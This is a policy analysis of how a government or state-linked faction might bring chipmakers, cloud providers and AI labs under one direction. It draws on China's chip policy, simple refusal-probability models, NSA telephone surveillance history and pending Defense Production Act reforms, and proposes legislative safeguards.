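| Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers | Had favored this for more than a year | Probably, because new American restrictions prompted the latest move |

The last row comes from a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

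Self-interest explains DeepSeek's choices fairly well. Cunningham estimates that one top Nvidia chip does the work of three to five Huawei chips in inference but eight to ten in training. A company that cared only about cost and was short of Nvidia chips would therefore save them for training and use Huawei's for everything else, as DeepSeek did after the failed attempt of 2025. The plan for V5 would be better evidence of state direction if DeepSeek trained on Huawei chips while it could still get enough Nvidia ones. But a lab that expects its access to Nvidia chips to shrink has its own reasons to switch early.

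### Where direction has fallen short

Chinese companies have kept buying Nvidia's computing power where they could. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. More than a year after the regulator's instructions, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance still had Nvidia budgets for 2027, and they are redirecting only part of that money. Companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Nvidia probably would not have set this requirement if those providers had few Chinese customers.

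DeepSeek also became a leading lab with little help from the state. It grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had gathered 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, as the journalist Lily Yu described in a profile of the company. DeepSeek did not take outside investment until 2026, when it raised roughly 50 billion yuan. Liang himself supplied about 20 billion of that, and the national AI fund was one of several smaller investors (China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026)). Officials were trying to keep hold of a private lab that had already succeeded, which is easier than creating one.

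Local governments complicate central plans because each wants its own AI industry. Beijing's city fund backs Moonshot, and the city of Hefei supplied most of the early money for CXMT, now China's leading maker of memory chips. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. This rivalry spreads chips and money across many sites, some of which have stood half empty. But it has also given companies a choice of backers, and Hefei's investment in CXMT paid off.

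Chinese officials can decide which Chinese lab gets Huawei's chips, but the supply is small and they cannot order factories to make more than they are able to. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component every advanced AI chip needs, as Huawei has. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing refrains from taking over AI labs partly because a lab could lose its best researchers. Officials might accept that risk in a war over Taiwan, or if an indispensable lab resisted them. Even then, The Cairo Review predicts that they would start with tighter licensing, control of compute and direct instructions, and leave formal nationalization for last.

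### What carries over to countries with independent courts

Much of the method would work in a democracy. Any government can attach conditions to data center subsidies, buy small stakes in companies, or favor a supplier that everyone else depends on. A chip shortage makes this easier in any country. The same limits would also apply, since American officials could not make a training run succeed by ordering it, just as Chinese officials could not in 2025.

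China's restrictions on people carry over least to the United States. Washington limits what technical knowledge engineers may share with foreigners, but it has no general power to stop them or their children from leaving the country because of the engineers' skills. The courts are another large difference. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and got most of the measures against it blocked. A Chinese lab that receives a quiet instruction about chips may have no written order to challenge, and Chinese courts answer to the Party. The lack of open refusals in China is therefore weak evidence that companies there are content to obey.

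China also has not visibly tested whether its AI companies would comply with the hardest demands, such as doing military work. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas several American labs have contracts for classified networks. Beijing's known instructions mostly concern chips, travel and investment, and companies could follow many of them while still making money. American companies might not challenge such instructions either, since Intel, Nvidia and AMD all accepted the US government's financial terms without going to court.

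## Whether a fragmented industry is easier to capture than integrated giants

A structural separation rule that split Google, Amazon and Microsoft by layer would turn three integrated companies into three chip designers, three cloud providers and three labs. Officials who wanted to control the whole supply chain would have to deal with more owners, but each owner would have less money and depend more on the others. Scholars disagree about which effect is stronger. Some point out that large companies have the money to fight a government, while others point out that officials have fewer people to win over when an industry consists of a few large companies.

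### Companies large enough to resist

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later analyzed the Defense Production Act threat to Anthropic, argues that companies like Apple, Google and Facebook restrain government surveillance because investigators depend on their cooperation to get people's data. The companies resist by insisting on formal procedure and going to court, designing products that are harder to search, and rallying voters and legislators. Judges and members of Congress then learn more about the government's surveillance.

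Anthropic used versions of all three against the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's trained refusals against the company, so a technique that works for the maker of an encrypted phone may be riskier for a military supplier.

*Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why size helps a company resist government demands. A large company can pay for years of litigation and has legal standing to sue. It also receives orders from so many offices that it can tell a normal request from a strange one. In 2016 Microsoft sued because the government kept attaching secrecy orders, often with no end date, to its demands for customers' data. The Justice Department tightened its rules on these orders in October 2017, and Microsoft dropped the case. Customers could not have brought that lawsuit because the secrecy orders kept them from knowing about the searches.

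The chapter compares large companies with individual customers, but much of its reasoning also applies to comparing large companies with small ones. A small cloud provider would see few government orders and might not survive a long lawsuit. If half its revenue came from one federal contract, officials could easily threaten it, then do the same to the next small provider.

Even the giants resist only some government demands. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each handed over at least some information in response to about 80 percent of American law enforcement requests. Many of those requests were lawful warrants, so the high rate doesn't show that the companies gave in easily. But Apple had complied at least seventy times with the kind of court order it publicly fought in 2016. The chapter suggests that Apple fought partly because strong encryption set its phones apart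 from rivals' products. Rozenshtein himself warns against relying on these companies to correct surveillance policy, since their executives have idiosyncratic views and the market rewards resistance only imprecisely.

### Fewer people to persuade

In two cases described in a Harvard Law Review chapter, the US government reached millions of people's messages by persuading the managers of a single company. During the Second World War, Western Union gave the government copies of all its international cables under a handshake agreement, and it continued to do so for another thirty years without any legal basis. After September 2001, AT&T gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to an enormous amount of internet traffic, and leaked NSA documents call the company "highly collaborative".

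In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, takes the argument well beyond surveillance, writing that "the monopolist and dictator tend to have overlapping interests". A government can protect a monopolist's profits and get the cooperation of a whole industry in return. Columbia Law School's *The Age of Extraction With Tim Wu* describes a later book in which he links the power of technology platforms to a rise in autocracy.

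One of Wu's examples could support either side. President Theodore Roosevelt invited Standard Oil's leaders to a secret meeting and asked whether they would accept government oversight. They refused. His administration sued the company in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke it into 34 companies. By 1912 Roosevelt was campaigning to supervise or nationalize the remaining monopolies instead of breaking them up. Wu thinks this would have put all commerce under a small group of monopolists, with the government controlling them "or perhaps vice versa".

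Concentration can also give voters a reason to want state control. Senator Estes Kefauver argued in 1950 that the public eventually steps in when monopolies gain too much power, and that the result is either fascism or nationalization. The conservative economist George Stigler wanted to dissolve big businesses to reverse what he called "the drift toward government control". Ackerman's call to nationalize the AI companies fits their prediction. If separation made the owners less alarming, fewer people might support a takeover.

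### German industry after 1933

Wu's most serious example is Nazi Germany. He quotes an American government report that concluded German monopolies "brought Hitler to power". Historians mostly reject this, and *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp, 2019) quotes several of them. Until Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, most leading industrialists ignored or opposed him and preferred the conservative parties. The Nazis got most of their money from membership dues and admission fees. Three weeks after he took office, Hitler's circle gathered some of the country's top industrialists and demanded 3 million marks for the next election campaign. The historian Thomas Childers calls this "political extortion" more than enthusiastic backing.

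Stapp accepts there is some evidence that concentrated industry helped Hitler consolidate power once he was in office. This narrower claim is the one that matters for recombination, since a state-linked coalition already includes officials. In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Crane (2020) examined business histories and the files of the American occupation authorities, and found the evidence for this claim compelling.

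Hitler was far from a dictator in his first weeks as chancellor. The Nazis held three of eleven cabinet posts, and soldiers did not swear loyalty to him personally until August 1934. Crane's *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (2023) describes how large companies gave him a second bureaucracy while he was still gaining control of the government's own. The chemical company IG Farben employed about 120,000 people and owned newspapers. On May 1, 1933, it lined up its plant workers to hear Nazi speeches. From August 1933, the arms maker Krupp dismissed workers who refused to give the Nazi salute. The head of IG Farben later became National Deputy for Chemicals, which let him run the industry for the state from inside his own company.

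Crane asks what would have happened if German industry had been less concentrated. Small companies might have been just as willing to trade support for favors, but each would have had less to offer. The regime also could not have promised them lasting monopoly profits without suppressing many of their competitors, who would have had reason to fight back.

Crane's evidence on cartels complicates this point in favor of fragmentation. Germany had about 2,100 cartel agreements by 1930, under which separately owned companies fixed prices or divided markets. Many of the cartels had scores of small and medium-sized members. In July 1933 a decree allowed the economics minister to force companies into cartels, and in 1936 another made the cartels part of the state administration. The occupation authorities thought that dealing with a few large, well-informed organizations was an "inestimable advantage"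 in a war economy. Crane concludes that the cartels contributed to this less because of the companies' size than because the companies were in the habit of colluding. Although the companies had separate owners, their cartels had already created the coordinating office the regime needed.

The German case has other limits as evidence. Small-business owners supported Hitler's rise much more than big industrialists did, so an economy of small companies is no guarantee against a dictator. The Nazis might have set up cartels from nothing, though more slowly. Crane also notes that today's antitrust law would forbid most of the conduct that concentrated German industry, so he doubts that protecting democracy requires much stronger enforcement. Most of the cartels united competitors, which makes them better evidence about companies in the same layer acting together than about whether a chip designer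 should own a cloud.

### A model of refusal

Fragmentation affects both how many companies officials must win over and how many substitutes they have if one refuses. A simple model helps separate these effects. Suppose each company independently refuses an official demand with a probability of 0.3. The figure is invented, and only the comparisons matter. Officials succeed if they obtain chips, cloud capacity and an AI model.

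| Structure of the industry | What officials need | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One separate company in each layer | All three | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34 percent |
| Three interchangeable companies in each layer | One in each layer | (1 − 0.3³)³ | 92 percent |
| One integrated monopolist | That company | 0.7 | 70 percent |
| Three integrated giants | Any one of them | 1 − 0.3³ | 97 percent |
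| Nine separate companies | All nine | 0.7⁹ | 4 percent |
| Three integrated giants | All three | 0.7³ | 34 percent |

The 92 percent figure is calculated in two steps. Officials fail in a layer with three interchangeable companies only if all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so they succeed in that layer 97.3 percent of the time. They need to succeed in all three layers, and the probability of that is 0.973 × 0.973 × 0.973, or about 0.92.

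Splitting one integrated monopolist into three companies cuts the state's chances of capturing the industry from 70 to 34 percent. This large drop is the best argument for structural separation as a restraint on government. Splitting three integrated giants into nine companies cuts the chances only from 97 to 92 percent, because officials refused by one company can try another. The American AI industry looks more like the second case.

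The results change if a company's size affects how willing it is to refuse. Suppose the three companies carved out of a monopolist depended so heavily on government business that each refused only 10 percent of the time. Officials would then succeed 73 percent of the time (0.9³), slightly more often than against the monopolist. In this example, splitting the monopolist makes capture harder only if each new company refuses more than about 11 percent of the time.

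When each layer has rivals, a smaller difference in companies' willingness to cooperate can cancel the benefit of separating the layers. Officials would have the same 92 percent chance of success with three integrated giants that each refused 43 percent of the time as with nine separate companies, three per layer, that each refused 30 percent of the time. If Rozenshtein is right that large companies resist more, the difference could be enough to cancel the whole benefit.

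### When one refusal affects the next

Companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose officials approach the three companies in a layer one at a time and punish the first if it refuses. The punishment might frighten the other two, reducing each one's chance of refusing from 30 to 10 percent. The probability that all three refuse would then be only 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.003, and officials would succeed across all three layers 99 percent of the time. But the punishment might instead anger the other two, or persuade them that their customers admire resistance. If each one's chance of refusing rose to 60 percent, the probability that all three refuse would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.108, and officials would succeed across all three layers 71 percent of the time.

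Evidence for the second reaction comes from a scandal rather than a punishment. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how heavily the agency relied on American companies. Customers abroad began to leave, and several companies started taking the government to court. According to The Intercept's *FBI Says Edward Snowden Is Reason Companies Are Resisting Handing Over Phone Records* (2016), the Justice Department's inspector general found that companies also became more resistant to FBI demands for customer records. Getting the records sometimes took months, and the FBI made far fewer of these demands. It used other methods instead, including overseas surveillance and ordinary criminal procedure, so the companies delayed the government more than they stopped it.

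An event that affects one company may not change how the others behave. In January 2006 Google refused a government subpoena for its users' search queries, which officials wanted in order to defend an online child protection law. Google eventually had to hand over only some of what they had asked for. Many commentators thought it wanted to repair its reputation, because it was about to launch a censored search engine in China. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL did not have that problem, and they complied with similar subpoenas.

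When public mood affects all the companies at once, officials who need only one company in each layer succeed less often, and officials who need every company succeed more often. Suppose that half the time the public supports the government and companies refuse 10 percent of demands, and half the time it is suspicious and they refuse 50 percent. The average refusal rate is still 30 percent. Officials who need one of the three companies in each layer now succeed 83 percent of the time instead of 92, because all three companies in a layer are more likely to refuse in a suspicious period. Officials who need all nine companies succeed 19 percent of the time instead of 4, because all nine are more likely to comply in a supportive period.

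This gives a faction a reason to move during a crisis, when the public wants companies to help. A court fight or a leak could change public opinion, but it would have to do so before the faction got what it needed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment, so there was no time to find out how other labs would react.

### Qwest and the telephone records

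The closest historical test is the NSA's collection of telephone records after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In May 2006 USA Today, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, reported that the agency had been secretly collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Another company, Qwest, reportedly refused to take part. It was the country's fourth-largest local telephone company and served customers in 14 western states, according to The Vindicator's *CIA director nominee defends surveillance*.

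Parts of this account are disputed. Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006) reported that Verizon and BellSouth denied within days that they had given the government calling data, while AT&T issued a statement about its obligation to assist government agencies. There is much stronger evidence that AT&T cooperated with the NSA more generally, because leaked documents describe it.

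Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, objected to the lack of legal process. In a statement carried by CBS News, his lawyer said that the authorities had shown a "disinclination" to use any legal process, including the special court for surveillance cases, and that Nacchio had concluded the requests broke telecommunications law. Qwest's attorneys agreed with him.

The date of the request is uncertain. Nacchio first dated his refusal to late 2001, after the attacks. But according to a news report reproduced by LawFuel, court filings unsealed in October 2007 put an NSA request on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the attacks. *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), the blogger emptywheel's notes on a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general, dates the agency's first letter to telephone companies to October 16, 2001. There may have been more than one request. If Nacchio refused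 only before the attacks, the case is little evidence of how companies behave in an emergency.

ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) reports that Nacchio also accused the NSA and other agencies of punishing Qwest by denying it contracts after he turned the request down. He put the loss at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*. He had a strong motive to make these claims, because he was appealing his conviction on 19 counts of insider trading and the lost contracts helped explain why he had been so optimistic in public about Qwest's earnings.

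If Nacchio's account is right, Qwest's refusal protected its customers for a time. A telephone company holds records only of calls that pass through its network, so AT&T could not supply Qwest's records. This gave Qwest more power to obstruct the government than an AI lab has when rivals sell models of similar ability. But AT&T presumably had records of calls between its own customers and Qwest's.

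The refusal did not stop the program. The other three companies' records covered nearly 500 billion calls in 2005, ABC News reported. The refusal did not alert the public either. Although separate ownership had produced a company that knew what the government was asking for and thought it illegal, most people learned of the program from a newspaper more than four years later. A lab that found out about an unlawful order might also keep quiet, particularly if its lawyers thought disclosing it was a crime.

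Qwest refused even though it was the smallest of the four companies and, by the account of its chief executive, Nacchio, had a great deal of government business at stake. The decision seems to have rested on the judgment of Nacchio and his attorneys. According to his lawyer, the requests continued until he left in June 2002, so officials may have hoped for a more helpful successor. Splitting an integrated company creates more chief executives, which raises the chance that one will refuse as Nacchio did but also gives officials more positions in which they can hope for a more cooperative replacement.

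The companies that cooperated faced few consequences. In 2008 Congress authorized the wider surveillance program and gave the companies that had taken part full retroactive immunity. Some carriers had already done more than answer requests. According to another inspector general's report, quoted in emptywheel's *Company B (Verizon? Sprint?) Stopped Playing Nice with FBI in 2009*, three carriers signed contracts with the FBI in 2003 and 2004 that required them to place employees with access to company databases in the bureau's offices. An executive who remembers this history might expect to lose a contract by refusing and to be granted immunity after complying.

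The large carriers may have had more power than they used. According to emptywheel's notes, Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA from 2005, believed that losing the agency's relationships with these companies would leave American electronic intelligence "irrevocably damaged". A refusal by AT&T would have hurt the agency far more than Qwest's did. So Rozenshtein is right about what giants can do, but the one company known to have refused in 2001 was not among the largest.

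### Between layers or within them

Separation between layers protects best where a layer has only one usable supplier. Suppose that nobody could replace Nvidia, while three cloud providers and four labs could stand in for one another. If each company had an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, officials would succeed 68 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.973 × 0.992). Nvidia's refusal would cause nearly all of their failures, and the cloud providers and labs would add almost no protection. If officials could use only chips already installed in data centers, they would not need Nvidia and would succeed 97 percent of the time.

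A separation rule could make capture easier. If Google had to sell its chip business, the new company might become an alternative to Nvidia for every cloud provider. That would be good for competition, but officials refused by one chip designer could then go to the other, which would raise their chance of success from 68 to 88 percent.

The number of competitors within a layer therefore matters more than whether different companies own each layer. Having several labs to ask helps a faction that needs only one working supply chain, but a government that wants to stop anyone else from training a frontier model has to control all of them, and each additional lab makes that harder.

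The faction's 92 percent also measures only whether it gets a model and the machines to run it. Keeping power could be harder if three other labs have equally good models and want to expose the faction. Rival technology companies have undermined one another before. Doctorow (2023) recalls that Facebook once gave people leaving MySpace a bot that fetched their old messages, and he writes that such fights ended as the industry consolidated. The leading labs still compete, but several share investors and cloud providers, and all of them may want the same government contracts. German companies also had separate owners, but they learned to act together through cartels.

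All these figures assume that a company can refuse. A lawful order with criminal penalties leaves it much less choice. If such an order cut the refusal rate from 30 percent to 2 percent, officials who needed all nine companies to comply would succeed 83 percent of the time (0.98⁹) instead of 4 percent (0.7⁹). Adding more owners would then restrain a government far less than limiting the orders it can lawfully give.

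## Laws that could stop emergency powers from recombining separated firms

A structural separation rule limits private owners. To stop a state-linked coalition from bringing chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under one direction, Congress would also have to limit a president's emergency powers. The Defense Production Act needs renewing, which gives Congress an opportunity to do this, and one renewal bill would also narrow the Act.

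### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let officials control the distribution of a material across the civilian market only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared. The controls would have to end after a year, although the president could extend them by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defense required it. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 7688, in February 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. It would also extend most of the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031.

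The bill adds its emergency requirement only to the subsection on civilian distribution, although the Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as a condition for using any part of Title I. The Pentagon could therefore still send a lab an ordinary rated order without an emergency. The subsection also mentions only "material", while Title I covers services and facilities too, so government lawyers could argue that they need no declaration to clear a data center. A cloud provider could respond that the Act defines materials to include services that support their use.

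Other changes would strengthen Title I. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Agencies could also waive or revise regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies, a category that probably includes advanced AI chips. Those regulations contain the exceptions that might let a company refuse a rated order.

The bill would move many spending decisions from the president to a committee of agency heads. The Treasury secretary would manage the Act's fund, and the White House budget director would coordinate the system. This would produce more records, but a president who wanted to misuse the Act could still appoint and dismiss all these officials. Large purchases and subsidies now require an act of Congress, but presidents regularly waive that requirement. The bill would replace the requirement and its waiver with written notice to Congress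 of spending above $100 million.

The bill would bar share purchases under the Act that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company. Officials could invest only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. They would have to send Congress the documents within 10 days, including those on any governance rights, and sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. The Act does not expressly authorize buying shares, so these limits would probably also establish that it permits this. The limits would not have covered the Intel stake, which the government bought with CHIPS Act money, or the golden share in U.S. Steel.

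Two smaller changes in the bill would make joint operation easier. Officials must currently consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies about a voluntary agreement. The bill would remove the ten-day minimum. It would also require three departments to set up reserve units of industry volunteers whom the government could call up in an emergency, and a coordinating office could draw its staff from these units.

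The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15. In June Davidson proposed adding its text to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The text could plausibly pass as part of the defense bill, since the previous year's defense bill extended the Defense Production Act from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

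A plain extension is easier to pass. The stopgap that moved the expiry date to December 11 passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The stopgap left the Act's powers unchanged.

### How easily a president can declare an emergency

The emergency requirement would do little to restrain a president, because emergencies are easy to declare. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress and names the laws he intends to use. The act does not define an emergency, and courts have rarely questioned whether one exists. Roughly 50 declared emergencies were in force by 2025, most of them supporting sanctions. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

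In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI and advanced chips, so that he could restrict American investment there. A president who feared a Chinese breakthrough could issue a similar declaration in an afternoon.

H.R. 7688 requires officials to use the powers "to address" the emergency, so they could not cite a hurricane to justify rationing compute. A court could enforce that requirement, but the president writes the emergency declaration and can make it broad.

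A presidential finding can extend the Act's spending powers to projects with little obvious connection to defense. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas capacity was critical to defense operations. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department relied on this in October to put $42 million into a gas pipeline to New York, where state officials oppose it. A Republican congressman in a close race joined the announcement. If a president can treat that pipeline as national defense, he or she could easily treat compute for frontier models the same way.

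### Why Congress rarely ends one

Congress meant the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to keep emergencies temporary. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and both chambers are supposed to consider ending it every six months. Originally, the two chambers could end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive this way without giving the president a chance to veto, and Congress changed the law to match. Ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

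In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override him. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency expire a month later.

The law also lets members of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency, but a majority can block them. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count toward the law's deadlines for such a vote. This prevented opponents of Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico from forcing a vote on the emergencies used to justify them.

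Some reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days without that approval and required a congressional vote for each yearly renewal. Committees in both chambers approved bills based on this idea in 2024, but Congress enacted neither.

The difference would be greatest near an election. Suppose a president declares an AI emergency on August 29, 2028, ten weeks before the presidential election, and starts rationing chips the same day.

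| Law in force | When the rationing would have to stop |
|---|---|
| The current Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps renewing it | No fixed date |
| H.R. 7688 | August 2029, or February 2030 with the extension |
| H.R. 7688 and a 30-day approval rule | September 28, 2028, unless Congress approves the emergency |

Only the last rule would force a decision before the vote. Even 30 days is a long time for a faction that mainly wants a copy of a model, since copying the weights could take hours.

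### Bills on military AI

Limits on emergency powers do not affect ordinary military contracts, so Congress would have to address those separately. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, tried to do so after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. His proposed amendment to the Defense Production Act would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One objection was that Congress had not yet decided how to handle AI in general.

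The dispute worried members of both parties. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Republicans worried more about losing ground to China, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*. The consensus seems to have survived, since the 41 to 0 vote came seven weeks after the senators' warning, but officials never carried out the threat.

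The U.S. Senate's defense bill, *S. 4784* (2026), would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. It would include standards for human judgment and a list of prohibited uses. This could strengthen contracts like OpenAI's, because the Pentagon can currently loosen that contract's limit on autonomous weapons by changing its own policy.

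The same bill would limit the Pentagon's shareholdings. It would create a new account, with a cap of $500 million, for buying shares only in businesses such as minerals, chemicals and batteries, so the Pentagon could not use the account to invest in an AI lab. Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) reports that the defense secretary would also have to certify that the department held no board seat, vote or other form of control in any company. These limits would not apply to the Commerce Department, which acquired the Intel shares.

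*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a provision closer to a rule against recombination. It would limit the defense secretary's power to change missile makers' contracts or intervene in their internal affairs. This would protect private companies' independence from their largest customer, but only in one industry. Another section would give the Pentagon more power over contractors by letting it suspend payments to those that broke its limits on dividends and share buybacks.

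The Senate bill calls for a plan to build private data centers on military bases. These could give the Pentagon more compute without taking it from anyone else, but the plan would not determine who gets commercial compute in a shortage.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the legislation in early December, so negotiators could drop any of these provisions.

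### Designing a rule against recombination

None of these bills would prohibit officials from putting chipmakers, cloud providers and labs under one direction, but a rule that did could borrow from several of them. The middle column of the table lists existing proposals, and the last column contains inferences about how they might apply to AI.

| Design choice | Existing proposal | Possible version for AI |
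|---|---|---|
| Bind the government as well as private owners | The Senate's limit on intervening in missile makers | No official may direct companies in two or more layers without specific approval from Congress |
| Limit joint operation in time | One year in H.R. 7688, 30 days in the emergency reform bills | Joint direction ends after 30 days unless Congress approves it |
| Approve each layer separately | None in these bills | Congress votes separately on chips, cloud capacity and models |
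| Tell Congress | Documents on share purchases within 10 days, in H.R. 7688 | Leaders of both parties see every order that affects a second layer within 48 hours |
| Speed up court review | Lawsuits go straight to the D.C. Circuit, in H.R. 7688 | The court rules within 21 days, and any company that loses chips or compute may sue |
| Restore separation | A duty to sell shares when feasible, in H.R. 7688 | Officials return capacity, delete copied weights and end shared management by a fixed date |

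The hardest term to define would be "direct". A rated order to a lab can affect a cloud provider and a chip designer through flow-down, even if officials contact neither. Counting every such order as joint direction would force Congress to vote on routine defense contracts, but exempting them all would let officials run all three layers through flow-down.

A threshold might solve this, such as requiring Congress to approve any order that takes more than 10 percent of a company's capacity in a quarter. In the earlier example of flow-down, the chip designer had to divert 15,000 of the 50,000 chips it expected to deliver, or 30 percent, so Congress would have to approve the order. The rule would also have to add up smaller orders, or officials could avoid it by sending ten orders for 3 percent each.

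Separate congressional votes on emergency control of chipmakers, cloud providers and labs would make officials explain why they needed each power. A chip shortage, for example, might justify rationing chips but not dictating what labs train. Congress could still approve all three powers in one resolution, particularly if the president's party controlled both chambers.

The deadline should be a calendar date, unlike the one for returning the railroads, which depended on a peace treaty.

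H.R. 7688 would send challenges to orders under the Act straight to an appeals court. That could save months, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. It would also keep these cases away from trial judges, such as the one in California who examined the Pentagon's reasons for blacklisting Anthropic under a different law.

### What such a rule would miss

| Design choice | Command | Purchasing | Shareholding | Takeover |
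|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind the government | Works if it covers every statute | Misses terms that companies accept | Works only if vetoes and board seats count as direction | Works |
| Time limit | Ends the orders | Misses contracts that run for years | Misses shares unless officials must sell them | Ends possession |
| Separate approval | Slows the move to a second layer | Misses contracts | Covers new stakes, but not existing ones | Slows a takeover of several layers |
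| Disclosure | Misses phone calls | Works if it includes classified contracts | Works, except for informal influence | Adds little, because a takeover is hard to hide |
| Court review | Works if a company sues | Weak, because willing sellers don't sue | Weak for the same reason | Works |
| Restoration | Returns compute, but perhaps not every copy of a model | Misses models on military networks | Forces a sale | Returns the company, perhaps without its best staff |

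Purchasing is the largest gap. The Pentagon can put the same "any lawful use" term in every lab's contract without declaring an emergency or issuing an order. Congress could forbid officials to blacklist a company for refusing the term, as Liccardo proposed. It could also rewrite the 2018 supply-chain law to cover only hidden or hostile acts, a proposal inferred from the narrower law that Anthropic used successfully in California. The Pentagon would still be free to buy from companies that accept its terms, and it should be, because a military has to be able to choose its suppliers.

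Officials who lost one power might also turn to another statute, as they did within hours of the tariff ruling. H.R. 7688 changes only the Defense Production Act, so a president would still have sanctions law, the Communications Act of 1934 and the power to seize factories when war is imminent. To cover those powers too, a rule against joint direction would have to apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

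The rule could also miss informal pressure. The Commerce Department lawyer who warned Intel that "rejection will have consequences" did not issue an order. Congress could require companies to report any official request to move chips or compute between customers, even a spoken one. Chief executives who supported the coalition would probably not report these requests, but their suppliers and customers might.

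### If the emergency is real

A country at war might lose time while Congress debates. In August 1941, less than four months before Pearl Harbor, the House voted 203 to 202 to extend the military draft. Requiring approval from Congress carries some risk that Congress will make a terrible mistake.

The rule can reduce that risk by letting officials act first. They could send rated orders to companies in one layer without special approval, and direct all three layers for 30 days before they needed a vote. Congress has acted faster than that when the danger was obvious, declaring war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passing the first War Powers Act within two weeks. If an attack kept Congress from meeting, the 30 days could start when it next met, but the rule would need an outer limit so that a faction could not benefit from keeping Congress away.

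Congressional leaders can be told about a secret project without exposing it. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders, including the Republican leader, about the atomic bomb because the Manhattan Project needed more money. They arranged the funding without telling their colleagues what it was for. However, three members who had agreed to keep the project secret were not much of a check on it.

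### If officials ignore the law

A statute can't physically stop officials who have decided to break it, but it can affect whether the people they need, such as a cloud provider's lawyers and engineers, cooperate. Under current law, those lawyers might not know whether an order to clear a data center was valid, and the safest course would be to obey. If emergency powers expired after 30 days without a vote of Congress, the lawyers could check whether Congress had voted.

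Congress could also expose companies to damages for obeying orders that continued past the deadline. The Defense Production Act's protection against lawsuits over broken contracts does not expire with the rest of the Act, but a new rule could withdraw it from those orders. A provider that kept a lab's compute for the government would then presumably owe the lab damages. But executives who remembered the telephone companies' retroactive immunity might expect the same treatment if the faction won.

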